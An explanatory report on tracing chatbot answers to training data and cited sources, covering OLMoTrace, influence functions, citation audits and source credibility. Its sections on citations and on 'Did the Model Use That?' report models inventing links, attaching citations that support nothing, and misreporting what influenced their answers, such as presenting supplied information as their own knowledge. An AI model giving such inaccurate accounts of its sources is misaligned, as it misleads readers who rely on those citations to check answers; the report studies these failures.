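A training document can support a model's answer. It can also be a cause of the answer, meaning that the model would have been less likely to write it without that document. The opinion paper requires only that the cited text support the answer, and acknowledges that the text may not have caused it.

The training passage ranked as most influential on a model's answer may not contain the fact in that answer. In an example from Google DeepMind, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, had a model with 8 billion parameters complete the sentence "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of". It correctly wrote "Addis Ababa". Their method ranked a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor of political science in California, as the most influential passage, but the biography does not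 state where Shumye died. The model may have learned to associate the first name with Ethiopia and then guessed the capital.

Someone who wants to know whether the answer is true needs an obituary of Shumye, which would support the answer even if the model had learned nothing from it. The professor's biography is also useful, because it suggests that the model was guessing.

### Matching the words of an answer

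The simplest way to trace an answer is to search the training data for its exact words. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does this for its Olmo models, whose training data is public. When a user presses a button below an answer, a tool called OLMoTrace highlights phrases in the answer and lists the training documents that contain them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's five steps.

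1. The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A stretch cannot run on past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and picks the lowest products, which favours long stretches and rare words. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
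3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards a document for containing the rarer words of the question and answer. Stronger colours mark the more relevant documents.

The first step is the hard one because the training data of the largest model that Liu and colleagues used contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. They build an index in advance that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, the software looks up everything from that word to the end of the answer. That exact text is almost never in the index, but one of the two entries next to where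 it would be shares the longest possible beginning with it. Each search takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the part of the list that remains, and the software runs the searches for all the words in parallel. In a test on 98 conversations, tracing took 4.46 seconds per answer on average.

Liu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to grade the documents for relevance. It rated 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five as relevant. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if it didn't support the answer. In their best example, the model being studied wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. A user could open a matching document, read the passage around the phrase and see which website it came from.

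Matching text from the training data can seem to support an answer more than it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, illustrates the method with an answer about Celine Dion. One matched stretch ends "when she won the 1988" and the next begins "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". Dion did win the contest that year, but neither stretch contains the whole claim. The tool would highlight the same words if the first stretch came from a page about a tennis player.

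The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a worse case in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. He asked a newer Olmo model for his own conference biography, and it falsely wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about somebody else, and none of the documents it highlighted were about Willison. A careful reader might take this as a warning, but someone who saw only the highlighting could easily think it confirmed the biography.

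Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many programs share. Paraphrasing would presumably cause the same problem in prose.

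Liu and colleagues warn users not to read the matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 went slightly further, telling GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

### Whether matches go with right answers

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether overlap with the training data helps detect hallucinations. They used RedPajama, a model whose public training data contains 1.3 trillion tokens, and counted how often short token sequences from each question and answer occurred in that data.

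On general-knowledge questions, wording that was familiar from the training data was a weak sign that the model would answer correctly. When a question the model got right was paired with one it got wrong, the first had the more familiar wording about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Familiar wording in the answer was an even weaker sign, because the most common answers were often wrong. The counts were more useful when the model had to copy its answer from a passage it was given. In that case, answers that were common in the training data were much more likely to be right than uncommon ones.

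The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better guide than any of these counts. Adding the counts to it raised the best accuracy at spotting wrong answers from 64% to 73% on one set of questions, although the results varied a good deal between runs. On the other two sets, the gain was under two points. The counting was automatic, and a person who read the documents could do better. A reader probably learns very little from the highlighting alone.

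### Estimating influence

Finding the causes of an answer calls for a different method. In principle, a developer could remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer became less probable. Doing this for every document would take billions of training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

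I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I(z, z′) | The influence of training document z on the answer z′ |
| θ | The parameters of the trained model |
| L(θ, z) | The loss, a number that is higher the less probable the model finds the text z |
| ∇L(θ, z) | The gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, showing how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases |
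| ᵀ | An instruction to multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results |
| H | The Hessian, a table showing how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves, averaged over all n training documents |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of that table, which converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move |

The formula assumes that the model has finished training, so the loss gradients of all the documents sum to zero. Removing document z takes away its gradient, and the parameters shift by roughly H⁻¹∇L(θ, z) divided by n until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. Multiplying this shift by the gradient for the answer gives the approximate change in the answer's loss. A large positive influence therefore means that the answer would become less probable without the document.

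Suppose a model has a single parameter and learns from 100 numbers that average 5. Its loss on any number is half the squared distance between that number and the parameter. Training sets the parameter to 5, and H is 1. The influence of a training number 9 on the number 8 depends on their gradients, which are 5 − 9 = −4 and 5 − 8 = −3. Their product is 12, so the predicted increase in the loss on 8 from removing the 9 is 12/100 = 0.12. Retraining without the 9 moves the parameter to about 4.96 and raises the loss by 0.122, very close to the estimate.

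For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix H would have 64 billion billion entries, too many for any computer to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that avoid this problem. GradSim leaves H out and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, estimates H from the gradients. K-FAC estimates H separately for each layer, using smaller matrices.

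The gradients are also a problem, because the software must compute one for every document in the training data, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but their index of 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes, even though their corpus of 160 billion tokens was small by current standards.

The formula also assumes that training has run until the parameters settle, but developers usually stop sooner. Retraining also involves chance, and random differences between two runs can be much larger than the effect of one document. Checking the estimates against real retraining takes a lot of computation, even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studied how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time for this check.

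### How well the estimates work

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar, an influence method, with BM25, the text search formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, on 5,415 facts. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of them, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. To test how much the retrieved passages influenced the model, the researchers trained it for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average rise was 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's.

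They also traced 1,592 answers that the model had got wrong. TrackStar found a supporting passage for 28.5% of these, compared with 51.5% of the correct answers. This suggests that a trace could help identify wrong answers, provided somebody checks whether the passages support the answer. The real difference may be larger, because many of the supported answers marked wrong were in fact right. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the answer key listed him as a comedian. The comparison is rough, though, because the correct answers included many that the model had not produced.

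Nobody could be sure in this experiment where the model had learned each fact. Sindlinger and colleagues came closer by training small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then training them again without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and without many that mention only one. If a model got a fact right after the first training but not the second, it had presumably learned it from the missing sentences. They then checked whether influence functions could identify those sentences.

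For facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right kind, and only 26% were for models trained on Wikipedia. The methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% on one. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one half of it, and 19% mentioned both. Some highly ranked sentences were just datelines, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such a dateline may well have affected the model, but it would not help anyone decide whether to believe an answer about Argentina.

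The Wikipedia model had learned 20.5% of the facts that its data covered, and retraining it without the relevant sentences lowered this by only 3.2 points. The filter may have missed some sentences, or models may piece together many facts from text that never states them. If they do, there is no document that a trace could properly cite for those facts.

Other recent findings are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that no attribution method performed best on every task in a recent benchmark. Attribution seems to work better for whole categories of text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that sampled 5.68 million of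 the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data. Literature mattered most for questions about social situations. When the researchers made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random ones. This helps developers choose training data, but it doesn't help a user trace a single answer.

A developer can also build the tracing in from the start. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), markers added to the data before training identify a source more definitely but require changes to how developers prepare data or train the model, while methods applied afterwards work on existing models but give only probabilities. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to tag each response with the part of the training data it draws on. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces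 a model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, that can trace any passage it generates to its training data. Neither approach can trace the answers of a chatbot whose developer did not build tracing in.

### Closed corpora, common facts and false ones

Outsiders can trace an answer only if they have the training data, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots keep theirs private. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that a model's information may come from a proprietary source that nobody outside can cite. A company could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own corpus and show users only the matches. It would risk displaying copyrighted text and personal information, and users would have to trust that the search was complete.

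Common facts are hard to trace even in an open corpus because they have so many possible sources. The *Communist Manifesto* came out on 21 February 1848, and according to counts from Zhang and colleagues, the string "21, 1848" appears more than 4,600 times in RedPajama's training data. OLMoTrace would show ten of the matching documents at random. Influence functions have a deeper problem, because removing any one of thousands of similar documents would barely change the model. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar retrieved fewer supporting passages for the most common facts than for moderately common ones. They suggest that the model learns the most common facts early, so the documents containing them have little effect on it by the end of training.

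Rare facts are easier to trace, and they are also the facts readers most need to check. But if the trace leads to a single web page, the answer is only as reliable as that page. A match proves only that someone wrote the words, which may be false. For example, the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon would produce many matches.

### What people make of training examples

In *Find By Idea* (2025), Joren Martens, a master's student at Hasselt University in Belgium, tested whether seeing training data helps people judge a model's answers. Martens further trained a small version of Meta's Llama model on 32 questions and answers about the Oscars, NASA and the Nobel Prizes. Next to each response, a tool showed the training examples closest in meaning to the conversation, with their sources. It displayed the top three on a podium in gold, silver and bronze.

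Twenty people asked the model six questions with the tool and six without it, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5. For one question in each set, the model had learned two conflicting answers, and it always gave the wrong one.

| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | No conflict in the training data | Conflict, and a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| With the tool | 4.75 | 3.06 |

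Without the tool, people trusted the wrong answers about as much as the others, but with it they could tell them apart, as calibrated trust requires. Almost all of the improvement came from higher trust in the answers without a conflict. Average trust in the wrong answers hardly changed, because some people noticed the conflict and rated their trust 1 or 3, while others missed it and gave a 5.

Many people missed the conflict because they read only the gold example and overlooked a silver one with the same question but a different answer. Some mistook the similarity percentage for the model's confidence in its answer, even after Martens had explained the percentage. Those who did spot the conflict mostly noticed that the gold example came from an unusual source, in some cases chatgpt.com.

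These conditions were very favourable because, with only 32 training examples, the tool could nearly always show the item from which the model had learned its answer. With a real corpus, it would often return something more like Willison's stock phrases. Most participants also had a background in computer science. Martens measured their trust but not whether they acted on it.

Larger experiments have used simpler AI systems that sort cases into categories, with similar cases from the data shown as an explanation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) had people predict incomes and guess occupations from short biographies. Examples led them to follow the AI more often when it was right, without making them less accurate when it was wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), examples helped people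 accept correct advice more than lists of a case's important features did. But people who saw examples were worse at sticking to their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and the paper warns that examples that look good can mislead people. It also cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which lists of features helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples did not.

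Examples can also make an AI seem better than it is. *EUCA* (2021) summarizes a study by Cai and colleagues of 1,150 people who used a program that guesses what they are drawing. Those who saw similar drawings felt that they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. People might react the same way to a chatbot's answer with matching documents beside it, though no controlled experiment seems to have tested this with a full-sized training corpus.

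Developers may want these traces more than chatbot users do. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, knew of no earlier work that had asked users what they needed from attribution. They interviewed 10 people who work with AI in fields such as health care and recruitment, then surveyed 31 developers. The main demand came from developers trying to work out why a model had gone wrong. These developers generally preferred to see the effect of a group of training examples rather than of a single one.

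## Whether a cited source supports the answer

Most of the links chatbots show lead to pages the system retrieved while answering. Anyone can open such a page and look for the claim it is cited for, so these links are much easier to check than training data. Researchers who checked thousands of citations found that most links work and lead to a page on the right subject, but the page often does not contain the claim.

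### How an answer gets its links

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system with retrieval produces citations. The system searches for pages, adds their text to the user's question, instructs the model to answer from those pages, and attaches links to individual statements. A deep-research tool, which writes a long report instead of a short answer, searches many times before it starts writing.

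Each step can go wrong. The search may return an outdated page. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters found cases of this for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and linked to a real BBC article, but one from 2006.

The model may also invent a link. It can write a web address one token at a time, like any other text, and produce one that looks right but has never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from 10 systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public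 archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, systems invented 3% to 13% of their links, although some of those pages may have existed without being archived. For four of the OpenAI models, every dead link counted as invented, which suggests that the models were not copying addresses from search results.

Software can catch most dead links before the user sees them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, but in a sample of these, most worked.

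When a link works but the page does not contain the claim, the error is harder to notice than a broken link. In May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and cited the Wikipedia article about Yle itself for the details of his election.

A system may add a page after the model has written the answer, as Bard's checking button did. Other links support nothing in the answer. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT below an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three. The others included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Yle, quoted by the EBU and BBC, calls references that only create an impression of research "ceremonial citations".

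### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) sets out rules for calculating citation precision, the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall, the share of claims fully supported by their citations. A citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision if the claim's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone.

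Suppose a chatbot makes four claims about a lighthouse and gives five links.

| Claim | What each linked page contains | Links that count | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1871 | Link 1: the opening year, 1871. Link 2: a different lighthouse | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| It is 34 metres tall and made of granite | Link 3: the height only. Link 4: the granite only | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| It has had no keeper since 1986 | Link 5: a history of the lighthouse that does not mention keepers | 0 of 1 | No |
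| Visitors can climb it in summer | No link | None | No |

Three of the five links count, so precision is 60%. The links fully support two of the four claims, so recall is 50%. If the chatbot dropped links 2 and 5, its precision would rise to 100% and its recall would stay at 50%. A system can therefore get high precision by citing very little. It could also raise recall by attaching every page it found to every claim, but this would lower its precision.

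Neither figure measures whether the answer is true. Both would stay the same if the first page gave the wrong year, and visitors may well be able to climb the lighthouse even though the chatbot gave no source for that claim.

### What the audits found

In early 2023 Liu, Zhang and Liang collected answers from four search chatbots: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Their 1,450 questions included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. The 34 people who checked the answers found an average citation precision of 74.5% and an average citation recall of 51.5%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, but the checkers rated its answers the least helpful. It often copied sentences from its sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers sometimes irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the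 evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. YouChat's answers seemed the most helpful, but it had the lowest precision and a recall of only 11.1%. This shows that an answer can seem helpful and still have very poor citations, though four chatbots are too few to show that helpful answers generally have worse ones.

Deep-research tools cite far more pages, and more recent audits have concentrated on them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. A language model made the last two judgements. These are the results for six of the models:

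| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore usually be reassured, even when the page does not contain the claim. The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports the claim, so a true claim fails if the page does not state it. The method may also be too strict. It applies a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without a link, although the link may belong only to the last one.

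The same researchers varied how many times two models could search or use other tools. With a limit of two uses, the cited page supported the claim 79% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, the figures were 17% and 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up which page contained which fact.

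More searching does not always make citations worse. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search and research tools. In GPT-5's deep-research mode, 79% of citations supported the statement they were attached to, compared with 31% in its ordinary search mode. The study also used GPT-5 to judge support, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of people who checked 100 cases.

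The EBU and BBC had journalists rate about 2,700 answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's. These problems included missing links and unsuitable sites as well as unsupported claims. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and often used phrases such as "according to" to credit a broadcaster without linking to it. The prompts may have encouraged this, because each began with a request to use the journalist's own organization's reporting where possible.

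Dead links are a particular problem in medicine. In a second test, Rao and colleagues checked 168,021 links that three models gave in answers to experts' questions from 32 fields. In medicine and health care, 17.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The medical figures were 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test did not examine whether the working links supported the medical claims, so the share of citations that are dead or don't support the claim is probably higher than these figures.

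### Whether citations are improving

The average precision of 74.5% in 2023 is close to the best results for deep-research tools in 2025 and 2026, and well above the weaker ones. This does not prove that citations have become worse, because the later questions often called for long reports and language models did most of the judging. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also counted each source as either supporting a statement or not, with no allowance for two pages that support it together.

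Two comparisons that used similar methods at different times are more informative, but they show opposite trends. The BBC ran its news audit twice, about six months apart. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot, and ChatGPT and Perplexity also improved, but Gemini stayed at about 47%.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, became more accurate but harder to verify. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 searches using questions from a standard test of factual accuracy, according to Search Engine Land. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Correct, fully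 supported answers therefore fell from about 54% to 40% of all searches. Google said the study had "serious holes".

If those figures are roughly right, a reader who rejected every AI Overview that its links did not fully support would reject more than half of the correct ones. When a claim is missing from the cited source, it would make more sense to look for another source than to reject the answer.

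### Whether the model used the page

A cited page, like a training document, can support an answer without having influenced it. Citation precision and recall don't measure influence, because they are based only on comparing the claim with the page. Nelson Liu, who led the 2023 audit, told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, "It's not clear how often these models directly rely on what was retrieved."

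Suppose a user suggests that a treaty dates from 1889 and the model agrees. The model's answer gives the user's belief some support if it would have given that date anyway, but none if it gave the date only because the user did. Similarly, when an answer depends entirely on one retrieved page, the model's agreement with that page is not a second opinion. Even when the answer does not depend on the retrieved page, the two may not be independent, because the page may have been in the model's training data.

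### Training models to report what changed their answers

*Did the Model Use That?*, from October 2026, tests whether models can report this kind of influence. The researchers define it by what happens when they take the information away, and use the results to make training examples:

1. They give the model a question and a piece of information that points to a particular answer. The model answers and adds a line stating what it relied on.
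2. They ask the question four more times without the information. These are the counterfactual answers.
3. They label the information influential if the model first gave the answer it pointed to, but gave that answer no more than once in the four reruns.
4. They label it non-influential if the model did not give that answer in the first place, or gave it in at least three of the reruns. They discard the cases in between.
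5. They correct the line about what the model relied on, leave its reasoning and answer unchanged, and train the model on the result.

In the treaty example, the model might answer 1887, 1887, 1901 and 1889 when it does not see the user's suggestion. Only one of these four answers is 1889, so the suggestion was influential. The procedure needs no human labelling and does not depend on whether 1889 is correct.

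The researchers score a model's reports by averaging how often it credits information that influenced its answer and how often it leaves out information that did not. Guessing scores 50%. Eleven leading models without this training scored between 50% and 66% on users' suggestions. Nine of them credited at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

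The researchers trained four smaller open models, and their scores on users' suggestions rose from 49–80% to 85–90%. Part of this test is easy, because a model seldom gives a wrong answer that a user has suggested unless the suggestion influenced it. Three of the trained models scored 74–82% when the researchers counted only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

Users' suggestions are also simpler than the pages a search returns. A harder test used long passages that argued for a wrong answer to a science question. One model's score on this test rose from 66% to between 77% and 84% over three training runs. Given two contradictory pieces of information, the trained models scored between 75% and 79%, or up to 82% with extra training on such pairs.

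Across several kinds of information, one trained model was wrong about whether it had used the information in 339 of 2,121 cases, or about one in six. Sometimes it credited information it had not used, and sometimes it failed to credit information it had used. The researchers examined 50 errors of each kind. In 48 of the 50 false credits, the model would have given the same answer without the information. In 32 of the 50 omissions, it presented an answer taken from the information as its own knowledge. Both errors were more common when the model was unsure of the answer, which is when a reader most needs an accurate report.

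The researchers warn that these reports could create unwarranted trust, and recommend using them alongside outside checks in high-stakes settings. One such check is to rerun the model without each piece of information. This is practical for a short answer with one source, but for a research report with 40 cited pages, four reruns per page would mean producing the report another 160 times and comparing every claim in each version.

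## Whether the source itself is credible

Even if a chatbot's link works and the page states exactly what the chatbot claims, the answer will be wrong if the page is wrong. Credibility is how far a source deserves belief on the matter in question, and it is separate from relevance, popularity and support. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about fishing quotas by citing a blog with a million readers. The blog is popular, it is relevant if it discusses those quotas, and it supports the answer if it gives the same figure. But it is credible only if the blogger is in a position to know the figure and likely to report it honestly.

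A source's type is only a rough guide to its credibility. Most people would probably believe a newspaper over a private individual. But Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) note in *Whose Facts Win?* that Americans in a 1951 study found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

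### Hard cases

A reputable outlet can be a poor source outside its field. The *New England Journal of Medicine* is an excellent source on a drug trial, because its editors and reviewers know how to check one. If it published a paper on computer vision, its reputation would be much weaker evidence that the paper was sound.

An interested party is sometimes the only source for a figure. A fishing company knows its own catch better than anyone, but it may gain by understating it. Its report shows what the company claims, but is good evidence of the real catch only if an outsider has checked the number or the number damages the company. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studies an Icelandic information service about the European Union that instructed its model to cite political parties and advocacy groups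 only for their own positions. This rule is sensible but hard to apply. The service's list of trusted sites included 19 addresses belonging to EU bodies, which are the best source for the text of EU law but have a stake in whether Iceland joins. It also included the Irish site of the European Movement, a pro-EU organization, although one of the study's reviewers rejected an article because the European Movement had published it.

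Reliable sites can support opposite answers to a contested question. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) use the example of whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A health news site reports a study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer among people who consume a lot of artificial sweeteners. A Reuters article quotes industry groups that criticize a planned cancer warning, and notes that regulators allow aspartame worldwide. Both articles may be accurate. Their credibility gives readers good reason to believe that the study and the criticism exist, but it does not settle whether aspartame causes cancer.

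One site can also publish very different kinds of page. In the Icelandic study, reviewers objected to several pages from Vísir, a mainstream news portal. Every one they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public, which the portal keeps separate from its news. Even an opinion piece can be the right source for some claims. One reviewer rejected a page as evidence of a fact but accepted it in another answer as evidence of what people were arguing about.

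An answer can be one-sided even if every source in it is credible. A chatbot asked about joining the EU could cite six honest, well-qualified economists who all favour it. Each source would pass an individual check, but the reader would get only half the argument. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers, who judged sources one at a time, could not have caught this, and they recommend scoring the balance of the whole answer separately.

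### Lists, ratings, signals and vetting models

The simplest way to assess a source's credibility is to check it against a list of approved sites, which the service's operator usually chooses. If the software enforces the list, it excludes every good page on an unlisted site and admits every bad page on a listed one. The list also gives whoever maintains it editorial power, which Einarsson and colleagues consider an uncomfortable position for a public body.

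A list of bad sites lets through any that its compilers missed. The Iffy index names 1,388 unreliable news sites. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, counted every site missing from the index as reliable. This gave full marks to the site What Does It Mean, which professional fact-checkers had given zero.

Human reviewers can instead give each site a score. NewsGuard, an American company, uses nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. It treats a score below 60 out of 100 as a sign that a site is unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale, with higher scores being worse, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Each organization decides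 what counts as good journalism.

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 sites. The correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The raters largely agreed on which sites were better, but they could disagree widely about a particular one. These are some of the scores, converted to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

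| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

A service that accepted only sites scoring at least 0.60 would admit Common Dreams, a left-wing site, under the first two ratings and reject it under the third. A single score also can't reflect differences in quality between a site's articles. Lin and colleagues point out that low-rated sites often reprint accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press.

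A third method rates sources with a formula based on signals that software can collect, such as links from other sites, a named author or a list of references. The formula's designer decides how much each signal counts, but site owners supply many of the signals and can fake them. Links mainly measure attention. Lin and colleagues use a link-based score to measure a site's importance, which they keep separate from quality. Authorship and references can also conflict. One of the Icelandic reviewers found a personal blog by a very experienced specialist that was full of statistics but had no references, and called its reliability a matter of judgement.

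A second language model could also check each page against written criteria before the reader sees the answer. Einarsson and colleagues propose this because human reviewers cannot keep up with live questions. Their reviewers earned about €10 per answer. Whoever writes the criteria would share control over which pages pass with the second model's developer, because the model's training affects how it applies the criteria. Each question would also cost more, since a second model would have to read the pages.

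Researchers need a standard to test such a vetting model against. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared credibility ratings from three models with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. A vetting model that matched these organizations perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. The Icelandic reviewers' comments on individual pages could provide a more specific test, although they are also only opinions.

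### Curated articles and the open web in Iceland

The University of Iceland runs the Icelandic service, Evrópuvefur, with government funding. Einarsson and colleagues tested it shortly before its relaunch, as the country prepared for a vote on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume EU membership talks. They used a model to write 287 questions covering the public debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one in two ways. In the curated mode, the system retrieved passages from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. In the web mode, the model ran its own searches, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages.

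Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but a curated article only as outdated, because editors had already approved it.

| Result | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
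| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, among all reviews | 71% | 81% |
| Factually accurate, when the question was answered | 89% | 85% |
| Cited relevant sources, when the question was answered | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable after minor edits, when the question was answered | 87% | 72% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The curated mode scored lower overall mainly because it often gave no answer. In 87% of these failures, the response stated that the service's articles did not contain enough information. For a public service, giving no answer may be better than giving one based on an unreliable page. When the curated mode did answer, it was about as accurate as the web mode, and reviewers were more willing to publish its answers. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the two modes answered different sets of questions.

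Reviewers flagged 110 web sources, 87 as untrustworthy and 23 as irrelevant. Their most common complaints were that the page was partisan, that it was an opinion piece, or that the answer should have cited the original source instead of a report about it. A few complained about dead links and paywalls, which are unrelated to credibility. One rejected a page partly for its odd layout, which the reviewer called "always a sign of unreliability". Two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times, too few to measure how well they agreed. The 35% is therefore the share of answers in which at least one reviewer objected to a source, and some of those objections may be wrong.

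A flagged source was also not a clear sign that an answer contained made-up content. Reviewers judged 84% of web answers with a flagged source to be free of such content, compared with 92% of those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Answers with flagged sources were also about as likely as the others to address the question and read well, so a reader could not have told from a polished answer that its sources were weak.

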